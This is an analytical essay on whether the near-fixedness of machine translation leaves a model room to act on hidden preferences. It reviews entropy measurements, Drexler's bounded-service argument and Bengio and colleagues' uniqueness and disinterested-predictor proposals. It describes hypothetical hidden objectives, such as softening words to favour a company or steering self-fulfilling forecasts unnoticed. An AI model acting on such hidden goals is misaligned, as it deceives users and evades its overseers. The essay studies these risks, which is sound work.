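# Does a nearly fixed translation leave a model room to act on its own preferences?

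## How translation models choose words, and what entropy measures

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn a text in one language, the source, into a text in another, the target. The source determines most of what a translation has to say, and anyone who reads both languages can check the result. This makes translation an interesting case for the worry that an AI model may acquire goals its developers never intended and act on them. If the source settles nearly every word, a translation model would seem to have little room to act on any preference of its own. Judging how little requires knowing how the model chooses words and how to measure what the source leaves open.

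### From source to target

A translation model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. They come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries, and a rare word is split into several tokens. One Google system split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the source and whatever part of the translation already exists. *Machine Translation*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses the example "The green witch arrived", which becomes "Llegó la bruja verde" in Spanish. At the first step the model has only the English sentence, and a good model gives "llegó" a high probability. Once "llegó" is in place, the model computes new probabilities for the second token, and it repeats this for each token until it reaches a special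 marker that ends the sentence.

The standard design divides this work between two networks. An encoder turns the source into a list of vectors, one per token. A decoder then builds the target from left to right, and at every step a layer called cross-attention gives it access to all of those vectors, so the source bears on each token of the output. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole target:

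P(T | S) = P(t₁ | S) × P(t₂ | S, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | S, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

S stands for the source, T for the target, and t₁ to tₙ for the target's tokens.

The same scheme works letter by letter. In *How Much Information Does a Human Translator Add to the Original?*, Zoph, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2015) give the Spanish "Pido que hagamos un minuto de silencio" and the unfinished English "I should like to ob", and ask for the next character. A reader of Spanish will guess "s", for "observe". Two letters earlier the guess would have been harder, since the translator could also have written "ask" or "propose". Uncertainty in a translation tends to be concentrated at a few points where the text could go several ways, with long stretches between them where it is nearly fixed.

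Developers train the model to produce these probabilities using a parallel corpus, a large collection of source texts with their translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. For each pair, the training program feeds the model the source and the human translation, called the reference, up to some point. It then records the probability the model gives to the next token in the reference. The negative logarithm of that probability is the cross-entropy loss. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits, and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The program repeats this for each token, always continuing from the human text even where the model gave a different token the highest probability, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss.

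This loss contains no term for meaning or quality, so giving probability to a good synonym doesn't reduce the loss on an example where the translator chose another word. But the synonym appears in other examples across a large corpus, and the total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often translators choose each option. If translators render a phrase one way 70 percent of the time and another way 30 percent, training pushes the model towards a 70–30 split.

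A dedicated translation system trains only on pairs of source and target text. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting upcoming words in a broad range of text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *N-gram Language Models* (2026). It is usually trained further to follow instructions, and translation is one of many tasks it can do.

Decoding is the procedure that uses a model's probabilities to pick one text, and developers can choose among several kinds. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end marker. Greedy decoding starts with "yes", which has a probability of 0.5 as the first word, while "ok" has 0.4. The most probable next word is a second "yes", at 0.4, so "yes yes" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "Ok ok" has a higher probability,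 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Beam search, the usual method in machine translation, reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished translations as it goes. Suppose the beam width is 2 and the target is the English sentence about the witch. In the textbook's made-up figures, the two best openings are "the", at about 0.40, and "arrived", at about 0.20. The search extends both with every token in the vocabulary, scores all the results and keeps the best two. These are "the green" and "the witch", so "arrived" drops out. Widths between 5 and 10 are normal. Each added token multiplies the translation's probability by a number no greater than one, so long sentences score worse than short ones. Developers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length.

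Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates a few dozen candidate translations and keeps the one most similar to the rest.

Greedy decoding and beam search involve no chance, so the same model with the same source should return the same text every time, however widely its probabilities are spread. Sampling picks words at random according to those probabilities, so its output can vary. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) compared sampling with beam search. They picked ten target words, replaced every occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes in a set proportion, trained a new model on the altered data and counted how often each substitute came out. Sampling closely matched the set proportion at every rate they tried, but beam search produced the more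 common substitute far more often than its share of the data. The model had learned the proportions well, and beam search exaggerated them.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before one learns it. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), described the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter that remain necessary under the most efficient encoding. For a choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

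H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If one word is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. If two words are equally likely, it is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. The model can still choose the rare word, which carries 6.64 bits of surprise, but its low probability means it adds little to the average.

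A few bits per token can represent a very large number of different texts, because each added bit doubles the number of options. Zoph and colleagues remark that if a short sentence had a million equally likely translations, it would take only 20 bits to specify one of them. For a sentence of ten tokens, that is 2 bits per token, which is equivalent to four equally likely options at each of ten places (4¹⁰ is a little over a million).

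The entropy of translations taken by themselves is not the figure of interest, because a translator has the source to hand. Conditional entropy, written H(T|S), is the average number of bits still needed to specify the target once the source is known:

H(T|S) = Σ P(s) × H(T | S = s)

The sum runs over all sources s and weights the uncertainty that each one leaves by how often it occurs. For example, English uses "brother" for any male sibling, whereas Mandarin has *gege* for an older brother and *didi* for a younger one. Suppose half of all sources contain the bare word "brother", a quarter "older brother" and a quarter "younger brother", and translators who meet the bare word choose *gege* half of the time. Guessing the Mandarin word without seeing the English would then involve 1 bit of uncertainty. The English phrases that give the age leave 0 bits and the bare "brother" leaves 1 bit,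 so H(T|S) is 0.5 bits, although no single source leaves half a bit.

Nobody knows the true probabilities with which human translators choose their words, so researchers estimate conditional entropy by running a model over translations it wasn't trained on and averaging the loss. Given enough text, this average, called cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the true conditional entropy. The gap between them depends on how wrong the model's probabilities are, so a better model may lower the estimate. For example, if translators divide evenly between two words and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss is about 1.74 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

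Zoph and colleagues treated the same idea as a file compression problem. A program that predicts the human translator's next character well can store the translation in fewer bits, if the recipient already has the source. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the information the translator added.

Perplexity, which is two to the power of the average bits per token, expresses the same quantity as a number of options. A perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per token, means that the next token is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely ones. Ott and colleagues report perplexities on held-out text of 2.56 for their English–French model and 6.36 for their English–German model, or about 1.4 and 2.7 bits per token.

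| Case | Bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One certain word | 0 | 1 |
| Two words, 99 to 1 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| Two equally likely words | 1 | 2 |
| English–French model, average per token | 1.36 | 2.56 |
| Four equally likely words | 2 | 4 |
| English–German model, average per token | 2.67 | 6.36 |

Part of the gap between the German and French figures may reflect a weaker German model, which had 4.5 million training pairs compared with 35.5 million for the French one. The figures therefore don't establish that German leaves translators twice as much freedom as French. Bits per token are also hard to compare between systems with different vocabularies, because a token may be a word or a fragment. Training software often uses natural logarithms to calculate loss, and dividing that loss by 0.693 converts it to bits.

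### What counts as a preference

Entropy measures the spread of possible outputs, but not what decides between them. A preference may be one of the things that does. Preference can be defined functionally, without reference to feelings, as a stable internal state that makes a model favour some outcomes over others and would steer its choices if it had the chance. A chess program has something like this, because its scoring of positions favours those that lead to a win and steers every move. We can say this without settling whether the program experiences anything. Since the definition includes what the state would do given the chance, a model can have a preference before it has had an opportunity to act on it.

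If a translation model favoured texts flattering to a certain company, we would expect it to choose the milder of two French words for a fault in the company's product and the warmer of two German words for its service, but not to do the same for the company's competitors. The only thing these word choices share is the outcome they promote, and that shared outcome would justify saying that the model has a preference.

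A statistical habit of choosing certain words does not involve a preference for any result beyond the word choice. In the experiment by Ott and colleagues, beam search chose the more common substitute too often. This bias toward particular words came from their frequency in the training data together with the decoding rule, and it disappeared under sampling. It can be explained without supposing that anything in the model favoured a further result.

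Errors are a separate case because they are failures at the task. Ott and colleagues explained one kind, in which the model copies the source instead of translating it. In the English–German and English–French training sets they examined, between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the supposed translations were largely copies of the source. Their English–French model also produced copies, which made up about 2.9 percent of its outputs with a beam width of 5 and about 3.5 percent with a width of 20. The first word of a copy has a low probability, but after three copied tokens the rest becomes almost certain. A wide beam is more likely to retain the improbable opening, and the copy then scores higher than the genuine translations. The behaviour therefore results from copies in the training data and the way beam search works, and filtering the data greatly reduced the problem.

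A single translation seldom shows why a model chose a particular word. A mild word for a product fault may reflect a preference, the word's frequency in the corpus, or a misreading of the source. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would have to vary the wording and the stakes separately, and try more than one decoding method.

A hidden objective is a preference that differs from the assigned task and is not apparent from ordinary behaviour. The model that favours the company would have one if its translations looked normal to users and developers. A stable lean towards accurate translation would also be a preference under the functional definition, but not a hidden objective, because the developers asked for accuracy.

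## The argument, its premises and its three possible conclusions

A translation model that favoured one company over its competitors could act on that preference only through the texts it produced, and the source has already settled most of the words in them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The source nearly fixes the correct output. For a translator who has the source, few bits remain to specify the target.
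2. Training penalises wrong outputs, or readers notice them.
3. Few acceptable outputs therefore remain for any given source.
4. A preference can affect the world only by choosing among those acceptable outputs.

If all of this is true, a translation model has little room to act on a preference, whatever the preference may be.

Suppose a model that favours the manufacturer is translating an English incident report into French, and the report contains the sentence "The device caught fire while charging". "The device" can be translated as *appareil* or *dispositif*, "caught fire" as *a pris feu* or *s'est enflammé*, and "while charging" as *pendant la charge* or *lors de la charge*. These options combine into eight translations, so the choice among them carries at most 3 bits of information. None of the eight helps the manufacturer much. Writing that the device merely grew warm would help more,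 but anyone who compared the two texts would see the mistake.

### What the premises assume

Low conditional entropy doesn't show that the valid set, meaning all the target texts that competent judges would accept, is small. A wording that translators almost never use adds almost nothing to the entropy, even if every competent judge would accept it. To conclude that the set is small, one has to add the premise that the model keeps to common wordings, or count the correct texts separately.

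Penalties in training and complaints from readers also differ in what they cover. The training loss covers every token of the corpus, but developers see it as an average. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of only 0.01 at one place in a million tokens. The loss there is 6.6 bits, which adds less than 0.00001 bits per token to the average, too little for developers to notice. Readers may also miss such an error, because most people who ask for a translation can't read the source. They will notice a garbled sentence but may overlook a wrong dose in a fluent one.

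The argument therefore needs a narrow tolerance. The tolerance is the set of outputs that a training signal, metric or reader accepts without penalty or complaint. It may be wider than the valid set, as when the wrong dose is accepted, or narrower, as when the training loss penalises a good synonym.

Premise 4 assumes that text is the model's only channel to the world, which is plausible for a dedicated translation system that takes in one text and returns another. It also assumes that the model stays inside the acceptable set, which low entropy doesn't guarantee. A model disposed to mistranslate on some rare occasion could still do so after deployment, when a training loss no longer corrects it. Its accuracy then depends on the dispositions it has after training and on any checks its users run.

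### Three claims with different supports

The same premises can seem to support three conclusions, about what a preference can do, whether one will arise, and whether one is there.

| Claim | Content | Premises used | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression claim | Low conditional entropy leaves a preference little room to affect the output | 1 to 4 | None |
| Formation claim | Training on low-entropy targets gives a model little reason to acquire preferences | 1, and the training part of 2 | Training builds in little that does not improve the score |
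| Absence claim | Accurate translation is evidence that no hidden objective exists | 1 and 2, so that judges can recognise accuracy | A hidden objective would make the translations less accurate |

Only the expression claim follows from the four premises. It leaves open whether the model has any preferences. It would hold even for a model with many strange goals, provided the model could act on them only by choosing among acceptable texts.

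The formation claim concerns training. A model that reads the source well can already predict most of the reference translation, and a preference about companies or elections would seldom improve the prediction, so the loss does not favor forming one. The exception is where the source leaves the wording open. If the human translators in the corpus tended to soften criticism, a model that learned to do the same would predict their texts better. Low entropy limits how much of this there is to learn. But the claim also assumes that training instills little that doesn't improve prediction. A preference might instead arise as a by-product of some useful ability, or remain from earlier training on other kinds of text.

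The absence claim has the weakest support, and the expression claim undermines it. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Accurate translation therefore counts against a hidden objective only if a model with such an objective would translate worse. But if preferences have almost no room to affect the output, models with and without a hidden objective will produce nearly the same translations. Accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for someone who is more confident in the expression claim. The formation claim might still give grounds to expect no hidden objective, but those grounds would come from knowing how the developers trained the model and would depend little on its translations.

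### Translation as a bounded task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already reached a similar conclusion about the safety of translation models without using entropy, calling translation "a safe, potentially superintelligent service". Drexler was arguing against the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals into the indefinite future. He proposed that people could get the same abilities from a large collection of services, each built for its own task. Translation was his example of a service that could have vast knowledge and still do only its job.

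In Drexler's account, a translation system maps one string of text to another, and then the episode ends. Doing this superbly would take broad knowledge, including psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these, but Drexler argues that such knowledge doesn't make the system an agent. If developers optimise for both quality and efficiency, any computation used for something other than translating is waste, and strong optimisation will tend to remove it. He therefore sees little to gain from modelling the system as maximising utility over future states of the world. The usual worries about self-preservation and acquiring resources come from open-ended goals, which such a task doesn't require.

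Drexler's argument doesn't depend on how many translations are correct. He expects broad knowledge to be just as unthreatening in itself when applied to driving cars or engineering urban transport systems, although he leaves open how many tasks share the character of translation. A city could have many acceptable transport systems, so near-uniqueness can't be what makes the task safe in his account. The entropy argument doesn't require short episodes, because a model that translated a thousand-page book with one continuous memory would have a long task but a nearly fixed output.

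Of the three claims, Drexler's argument most supports the formation claim, because pressure for efficiency favours removing preferences that don't help. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how much computation a preference uses. Long-range planning towards some private end would use a good deal, and tight optimisation might well remove it, but a slight lean towards kinder words for one company could use almost none. He also points out that nobody has to define translation formally, since the training data, the objective and the limits on resources define the task implicitly. Optimisation doesn't settle anything that these leave open.

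Looking back in 2023, he noted that he had expected specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single general language model could now translate, summarise, converse and write code. He thought that fine-tuning and prompts for specific, episodic tasks helped to keep such a model on task, if imperfectly. He also said that, given the right prompt, such models would readily play the part of an AI system proposing plans for world conquest. When such a model translates, the limits of its task come largely from its fine-tuning and prompt.

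### The demand for a single correct answer

A claim closer to the expression claim comes from work on AI systems that only answer questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They recognise that its answers could still change the world, because people act on them. Suppose that a forecast of a bank's survival would keep its depositors calm, while a forecast of its collapse would start a run, so that either forecast would come true. Accuracy alone would then favour neither forecast, and a hidden goal could determine which one the system gave without making its answer less accurate.

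Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the system have "only one valid probability for each query". If several answers were equally correct, they argue, the system would have "degrees of freedom" with which to influence events. The case they analyse in detail comes from the definition of conditional probability:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Any number would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden process could supply whichever number suited it. The proposed remedy is to keep the questions consistent and have a separate check reject any query whose premise has a probability at or near zero.

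They require a single probability as the answer, such as a 30 percent chance of rain, but they don't require a single wording for it. The expression claim relies on the same principle, that a preference can't affect which correct answer a model gives when the task allows only one.

Bengio and colleagues also make a claim close to the formation claim. In their design, a theory of the world starts with a lower probability the longer its description is, so adding ten bits of hidden instructions would divide that probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A hidden agenda would also compete with accurate prediction for limited computing power. They say the threat of hidden agendas needs more research. The calculation doesn't apply well to translation models, because the cross-entropy loss has no term for the length of a theory.

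A later paper by an overlapping group restates the uniqueness requirement as a condition on the training objective. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write Pₙ for the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of n observations. The objective J measures how far a predictor Q departs from them:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

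So there is exactly one best predictor, and training should approach it. But Bengio and colleagues state that this "alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice", where implicit agency means goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, because training proceeds step by step and the resulting predictor will fall short of the optimum. They add a rule that no part of the training process (the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the model) may depend on the effects of the model's answers on the world. They call a predictor trained under this rule disinterested.

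To express the rule mathematically, Bengio and colleagues imagine relabelling future outcomes in ways that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and they require training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25 and 75 percent for an upward move will prove correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10, say, by forecasting a high chance of an upward move whenever the number was below 10 and a low chance whenever it was above. A predictor with the same symmetry would have to treat up and down as mirror images around zero. It couldn't use this strategy, because any push upwards at 5 would require an equal push downwards at −5. They acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards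 zero, which is its own mirror image.

They assign the choice between several self-fulfilling forecasts to separate code instead of the predictor. This code follows explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. There is still freedom to choose between forecasts, but developers can see how the choice is made.

For predictors that fall short of the optimum, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss, and the second is the most by which training could multiply that share. They expect the product to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated misjudgements. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires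 the predictor that should stop it to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to indicate scale, and they concede that neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice.

A dedicated translation system comes fairly close to being disinterested in this sense. Its loss doesn't depend on what readers do with the translations, although developers would reintroduce that dependence if they tuned it on users' ratings. The argument from coordination is less reassuring here, because a single softened word in a contract or diplomatic note might serve a preference without any other errors.

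Translation fails a strict uniqueness test if it is judged by single outputs, since the Spanish request for a minute of silence had several correct translations. Training may still have a unique best probability distribution, but a reader receives one text, and something has to select it. The translation argument therefore uses a weaker, graded version of the uniqueness requirement, which allows few degrees of freedom instead of none. Neither Drexler's case for translation nor the uniqueness requirement in its 2025 or 2026 form contains this graded version, so the four premises are a reconstruction with no canonical statement. Anyone who relies on them has to specify how many degrees of freedom count as "few" and show that the number is small enough.

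## How many bits the source leaves open

The most direct measurements of how much the source leaves open are for Spanish and English, using speeches from the European Parliament. One measurement used a compression program, and another used people guessing letters. The people needed about half as many bits as the program, so the answer depends a good deal on who or what does the predicting.

### Compressing a translation

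Zoph and colleagues worked with nearly two million pairs of Spanish and English passages, mostly single sentences. The English text took up 294.5 megabytes. They first compressed it without the Spanish, using a program that predicts each character by counting which characters followed the same short string earlier in the text. This reduced the English to 48.5 megabytes, or 1.32 bits per character.

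For the bilingual version, they added a translation model. At each point it estimated which Spanish word the English text had reached, listed the English words that could translate it, and turned these into probabilities for the next letter. If "monkey" had a probability of 0.4, "car" 0.3, "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.1, then the letter "c" had a probability of 0.5. The program blended these probabilities with those from the letter counts, giving more weight to whichever set favoured one letter more strongly. Using the Spanish text, it compressed the English to 35.0 megabytes, or 0.95 bits per character.

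The Spanish side alone compressed to 51.4 megabytes. Dividing 35.0 by 51.4 gives 68 percent, which Zoph and colleagues present as an upper limit on how much information the translator produced, relative to the original author. Having the Spanish saved only 28 percent compared with compressing the English alone. If these figures were close to the true values, the source would determine fairly little of the translation, and premise 1 would fail.

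But Zoph and colleagues had good reason to think their limit was too high. Their translation model used methods from around 1996. It had no way to mark a Spanish word as already translated, so it kept predicting that the word would come up again. When a Spanish passage was longer than 60 words, the program ignored it.

### Guessing a translation

In 1951, Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A player guesses each character of a hidden text until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of tries. For a text beginning "The broken v", the counts might be 2, 1, 1, 1, 11, 3, 2, 5, 1, 1, 1, 15. The characters at the start of new words are the hardest to guess. An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from these numbers. The numbers therefore contain as much information as the text, and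 they are easier to compress because most of them are ones.

In *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game*, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2016) showed players the Spanish source sentence, a Google translation of it, the English uncovered so far and some suggested word endings. Three individuals and a team of four bilinguals each worked through a few sentences of parliamentary speech, producing 2,378 guess numbers, one per character. The team guessed 94.3 percent of the characters correctly on the first try, and the individuals 90.5 percent. Three individuals and a team of three also played without the Spanish.

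To turn the record into bits, Ghazvininejad and Knight fitted a statistical model that predicted each number from the previous number and the previous character. They then tried it on numbers they had held back. This gave an upper bound of 0.48 bits per character. For the lower bound they used a formula of Shannon's, in which P(j) is the share of characters that took j tries:

lower bound = Σ j × [P(j) − P(j+1)] × log₂ j

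The result was 0.21 bits per character. Shannon proved this bound only for a player who always guesses characters in order of their true probability. People don't do that perfectly, so 0.21 is the less reliable of the two figures.

To get a best guess, Ghazvininejad and Knight ran compression programs through the same game. They knew how many bits each program needed, so they could tell that their method's upper bound was about 13 percent too high. Correcting 0.48 for this error gives about 0.42. Without the Spanish, the figure for human players was about 1.25. By these figures, a translator adds about 34 percent as much information as an independent English text would contain, which is half the estimate from the compression program.

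The sample is small, at 2,378 characters or about sixteen average sentences. The 0.42 may also be too low, because the machine translation on the screen could have repeated some of the human translator's wording if Google's system was trained on these same parliamentary proceedings. Without that overlap, the machine translation makes no difference in principle, because Google's system produced it from the Spanish and it can't contain anything about the human translator's choices that the Spanish lacks.

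All the text also came from one formulaic genre. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that poems took considerably more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, though their study didn't involve translation. A literary translation is probably harder to guess than a parliamentary one. The corpus also pairs the Spanish and English versions of a speech regardless of which language the speaker used, so in some pairs the English is the original and the player is guessing the speaker's own words from a translation.

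### One sentence in bits

The English passages in the corpus average about 150 characters. At 0.42 bits each, the amount left open once the reader has the Spanish is

150 × 0.42 = 63 bits

The two bounds give a range of about 32 to 72 bits. Without the Spanish source, the same sentence would take 150 × 1.25, or about 188 bits. So the source removes about two thirds of the uncertainty.

The remaining third still leaves many possible sentences. Predicting the translator's exact sentence is as hard as picking one out of 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, equally likely sentences. Even the lower bound corresponds to about 3 billion. Both figures are the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict as the real wordings, not the number of correct translations, because real wordings vary in synonyms, word order and much else, and some are far more probable than others.

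The same 63 bits are modest per word. The average passage has about 28 words, so each word carries roughly 2.3 bits, equivalent to a choice among fewer than five equally likely options. The uncertainty isn't spread evenly. At the players' success rates, a reader of the Spanish would correctly guess all but about 9 to 14 of the 150 characters on the first try.

Premise 1 is therefore reasonable for most individual characters but doubtful for whole sentences. Choosing between a mild word and a harsh one takes one bit if the two are equally likely. An average sentence leaves many times that open, though we can't tell from the total whether any of those bits concern mildness.

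### Other language pairs

A measurement by Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, covers 21 European languages and doesn't depend on human guessers. They trained one model to predict target sentences with the source and another to predict them without it, then subtracted the losses. They call the difference cross-mutual information, or XMI:

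XMI(S→T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

H_LM(T) is the average loss, in bits per sentence, of a language model that is given only the preceding target text. H_MT(T | S) is the same measure for a translation model that is also given the source. The difference is how much the source reduces the loss for these models, in bits per sentence.

To make the languages comparable, Bugliarello and colleagues used only parliamentary sentences available in all 21. That left 190,733 sentences for training and 2,000 for testing. They built 40 translation systems, 20 into English and 20 from it.

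| Direction | Bits without source | Bits with source | XMI | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 154.2 | 50.4 | 103.8 | 67% |
| German to English | 154.2 | 57.7 | 96.5 | 63% |
| Finnish to English | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 | 60% |
| Dutch to English | 154.2 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 56% |
| English to Spanish | 159.3 | 51.3 | 108.1 | 68% |
| English to German | 167.6 | 63.6 | 104.0 | 62% |
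| English to Finnish | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 | 62% |
| English to Romanian | 160.5 | 48.1 | 112.4 | 70% |

The source removes between 56 and 70 percent of the bits across all 40 systems, and 67 percent for Spanish to English, almost the same as in the guessing game. This agreement is encouraging because the methods share little besides the corpus. The bits per sentence are harder to compare, since Bugliarello and colleagues dropped sentences of more than 80 words or punctuation marks and kept only those that remained in every language.

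### Why a model's loss overstates the entropy

A model's loss on human translations is the sum of two things. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the identity, which in the notation used here is

loss = H(T | S) + average KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the number of extra bits a predictor needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of a model that misjudged two equally common words, the divergence accounts for 0.74 of the 1.74 bits of loss. An investigator who measures only the loss can't tell how much of it is divergence and how much is entropy. But the divergence can't be negative, so the true entropy is never more than the expected loss.

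The error can be large. The compression program needed 0.95 bits per character and the human players needed at most 0.48, so roughly half of the program's bits came from poor prediction rather than from the translator's freedom.

XMI has an error of this kind in both of its terms. Write I(S; T) for the true mutual information, K_LM for the error of the language model and K_MT for that of the translation model. Then

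XMI(S→T) = I(S; T) + K_LM − K_MT

True mutual information is symmetric, so the Finnish text reduces uncertainty about the English by as much as vice versa. The XMI values, 92.1 and 98.0 bits, differ only because the models' errors differ between the two directions and the test set is finite. XMI adds one error and subtracts the other, so it isn't a bound on mutual information. The column of bits with the source is safer for this argument because each figure there is an upper estimate of H(T|S).

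The figures from Ott and colleagues, about 1.4 bits per token for English–French and 2.7 for English–German, are upper estimates too. At those rates, a 30-token sentence would leave roughly 40 bits open in French and 80 in German. Part of this comes from the models, which spread their probability over more varied texts than human translators produce. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of translations using BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 100. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French scored 44.5 against each other on average, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2.

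Very few sentences, mostly stock phrases, recur often enough in the training data to estimate the entropy of their translations by counting, without a model. The English–French data contained the note "(The President cut off the speaker)" 798 times, with 36 distinct French versions. The entropy in that sample can't exceed log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and it is lower because some versions were much more common than others.

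Another way round the problem is to train models of increasing size and estimate where the loss levels off. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, did this for English and German with about 2.2 billion sentence pairs. They fitted a curve with a part that shrinks as the model grows and a constant, L∞, that remains:

loss = α × (N̄ₑ / Nₑ)^pₑ × (N̄_d / N_d)^p_d + L∞

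Nₑ and N_d are the sizes of the encoder and decoder, and the barred values are those of a baseline model. The constants α, pₑ, p_d and L∞ come from fitting the curve to each test set. When professional translators had written the target text, a model 2.5 times the size of a small baseline was enough to bring the shrinking part below 0.05 per token. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that this would take a model 11 times the baseline's size when the target was the original text and the source its translation. Translators' prose appears to be easier to predict than original prose, so a corpus that mixes the two directions probably overstates how much a translator leaves open. L∞ is only an estimate of the entropy, because it is the floor for one model design and one set of training data, and a different design might go below it.

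In an extreme case from the same study, Ghorbani and colleagues trained some models on English documents that another machine translation system had translated into German. Even the smallest of these models reached a loss of roughly 0.16. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, that is about 0.23 bits per token, or a perplexity of 1.17. There were signs of overfitting, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. Developers often add machine translations to their training data, and premise 1 is much closer to true for a model trained on another model's translations than for one trained on human translations.

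### Measurements with large language models

A large language model should guess better than the programs of 2015, and it could work through far more text than a handful of volunteers could. Nobody seems to have published a bilingual guessing game played by a current model, but related work from 2025 and 2026 still affects how to read the older figures.

Scheibner and colleagues ran the game without a source, using four language models on English text. The number of bits per character kept falling as the models received more of the preceding text, in many cases out to about 10,000 characters. The human players had at most a few sentences to go on. Both the 1.25 and the 0.42 would therefore probably be lower far into a long document, where a reader has had time to learn the subject and the translator's habits.

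Memorisation is a bigger obstacle, because a model that has memorised a translation can reproduce it using almost no bits. The loss is therefore an upper bound on entropy only for text the model hasn't seen. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports that the best language models needed about 0.7 bits per character, close to the lower bound from human guessers. The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting to news text and does not use the result as a bound on the entropy of the language. The Parliament's translations have been on the web for decades, so any new test on them would raise the same suspicion. There is no fresh supply either, because the Parliament stopped releasing official translations with its verbatim reports in November 2023 (Kunilovskaya and Pollkläsener, *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS*, 2026).

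Their corpus of English and German speeches contains some of the data needed for another estimate. It lists each word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) under several translation models. Their paper uses these values to predict where interpreters will hesitate and say "euh" or "hum". Averaging the values over the written translations would give an upper estimate of H(T|S), provided the models hadn't trained on the same speeches.

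Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, revive the idea behind XMI for general-purpose language models. They want to compare translation quality across target languages, but the usual scores depend heavily on the target's writing system. They therefore build a score on pointwise mutual information, log₂ [P(t | s) / P(t)], the single-sentence quantity that mutual information averages. Their experiments cover 44 languages and three model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

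Other recent studies measure how widely a model spreads its own probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities to measure its confidence in each word of a translation. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) has models produce 50 English translations of each Chinese sentence, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. However, a model's spread can be much narrower than that of human translators. A model that gave a single translation a probability of 1 would have zero entropy, but its loss on a human translation with different wording would be infinite. Scheibner and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one of their models, Qwen3 8B, whose entropy was consistently smaller than its loss on real text.

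### What "translation entropy" counts

Gross, Harel and Kanter (2025), in *Translation Entropy*, measure a quantity that sounds like H(T|S) but runs the other way. They took a token in an English sentence, replaced it with each of the roughly 30,000 other tokens in the vocabulary, and recorded which replacements left the French output exactly the same. Changing "Nice" to "nice", for instance, often made no difference. They repeated this in 30 sentences containing the token and kept the 24 with the fewest such replacements. Pᵢ is the share of those 24 sentences in which replacement i left the output unchanged, and the token's score is

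S = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

The reported averages with the MarianMT translation models are 3.6 for English to French and 9.5 for French to English, after discarding rare replacements and the five highest-scoring tokens out of 100.

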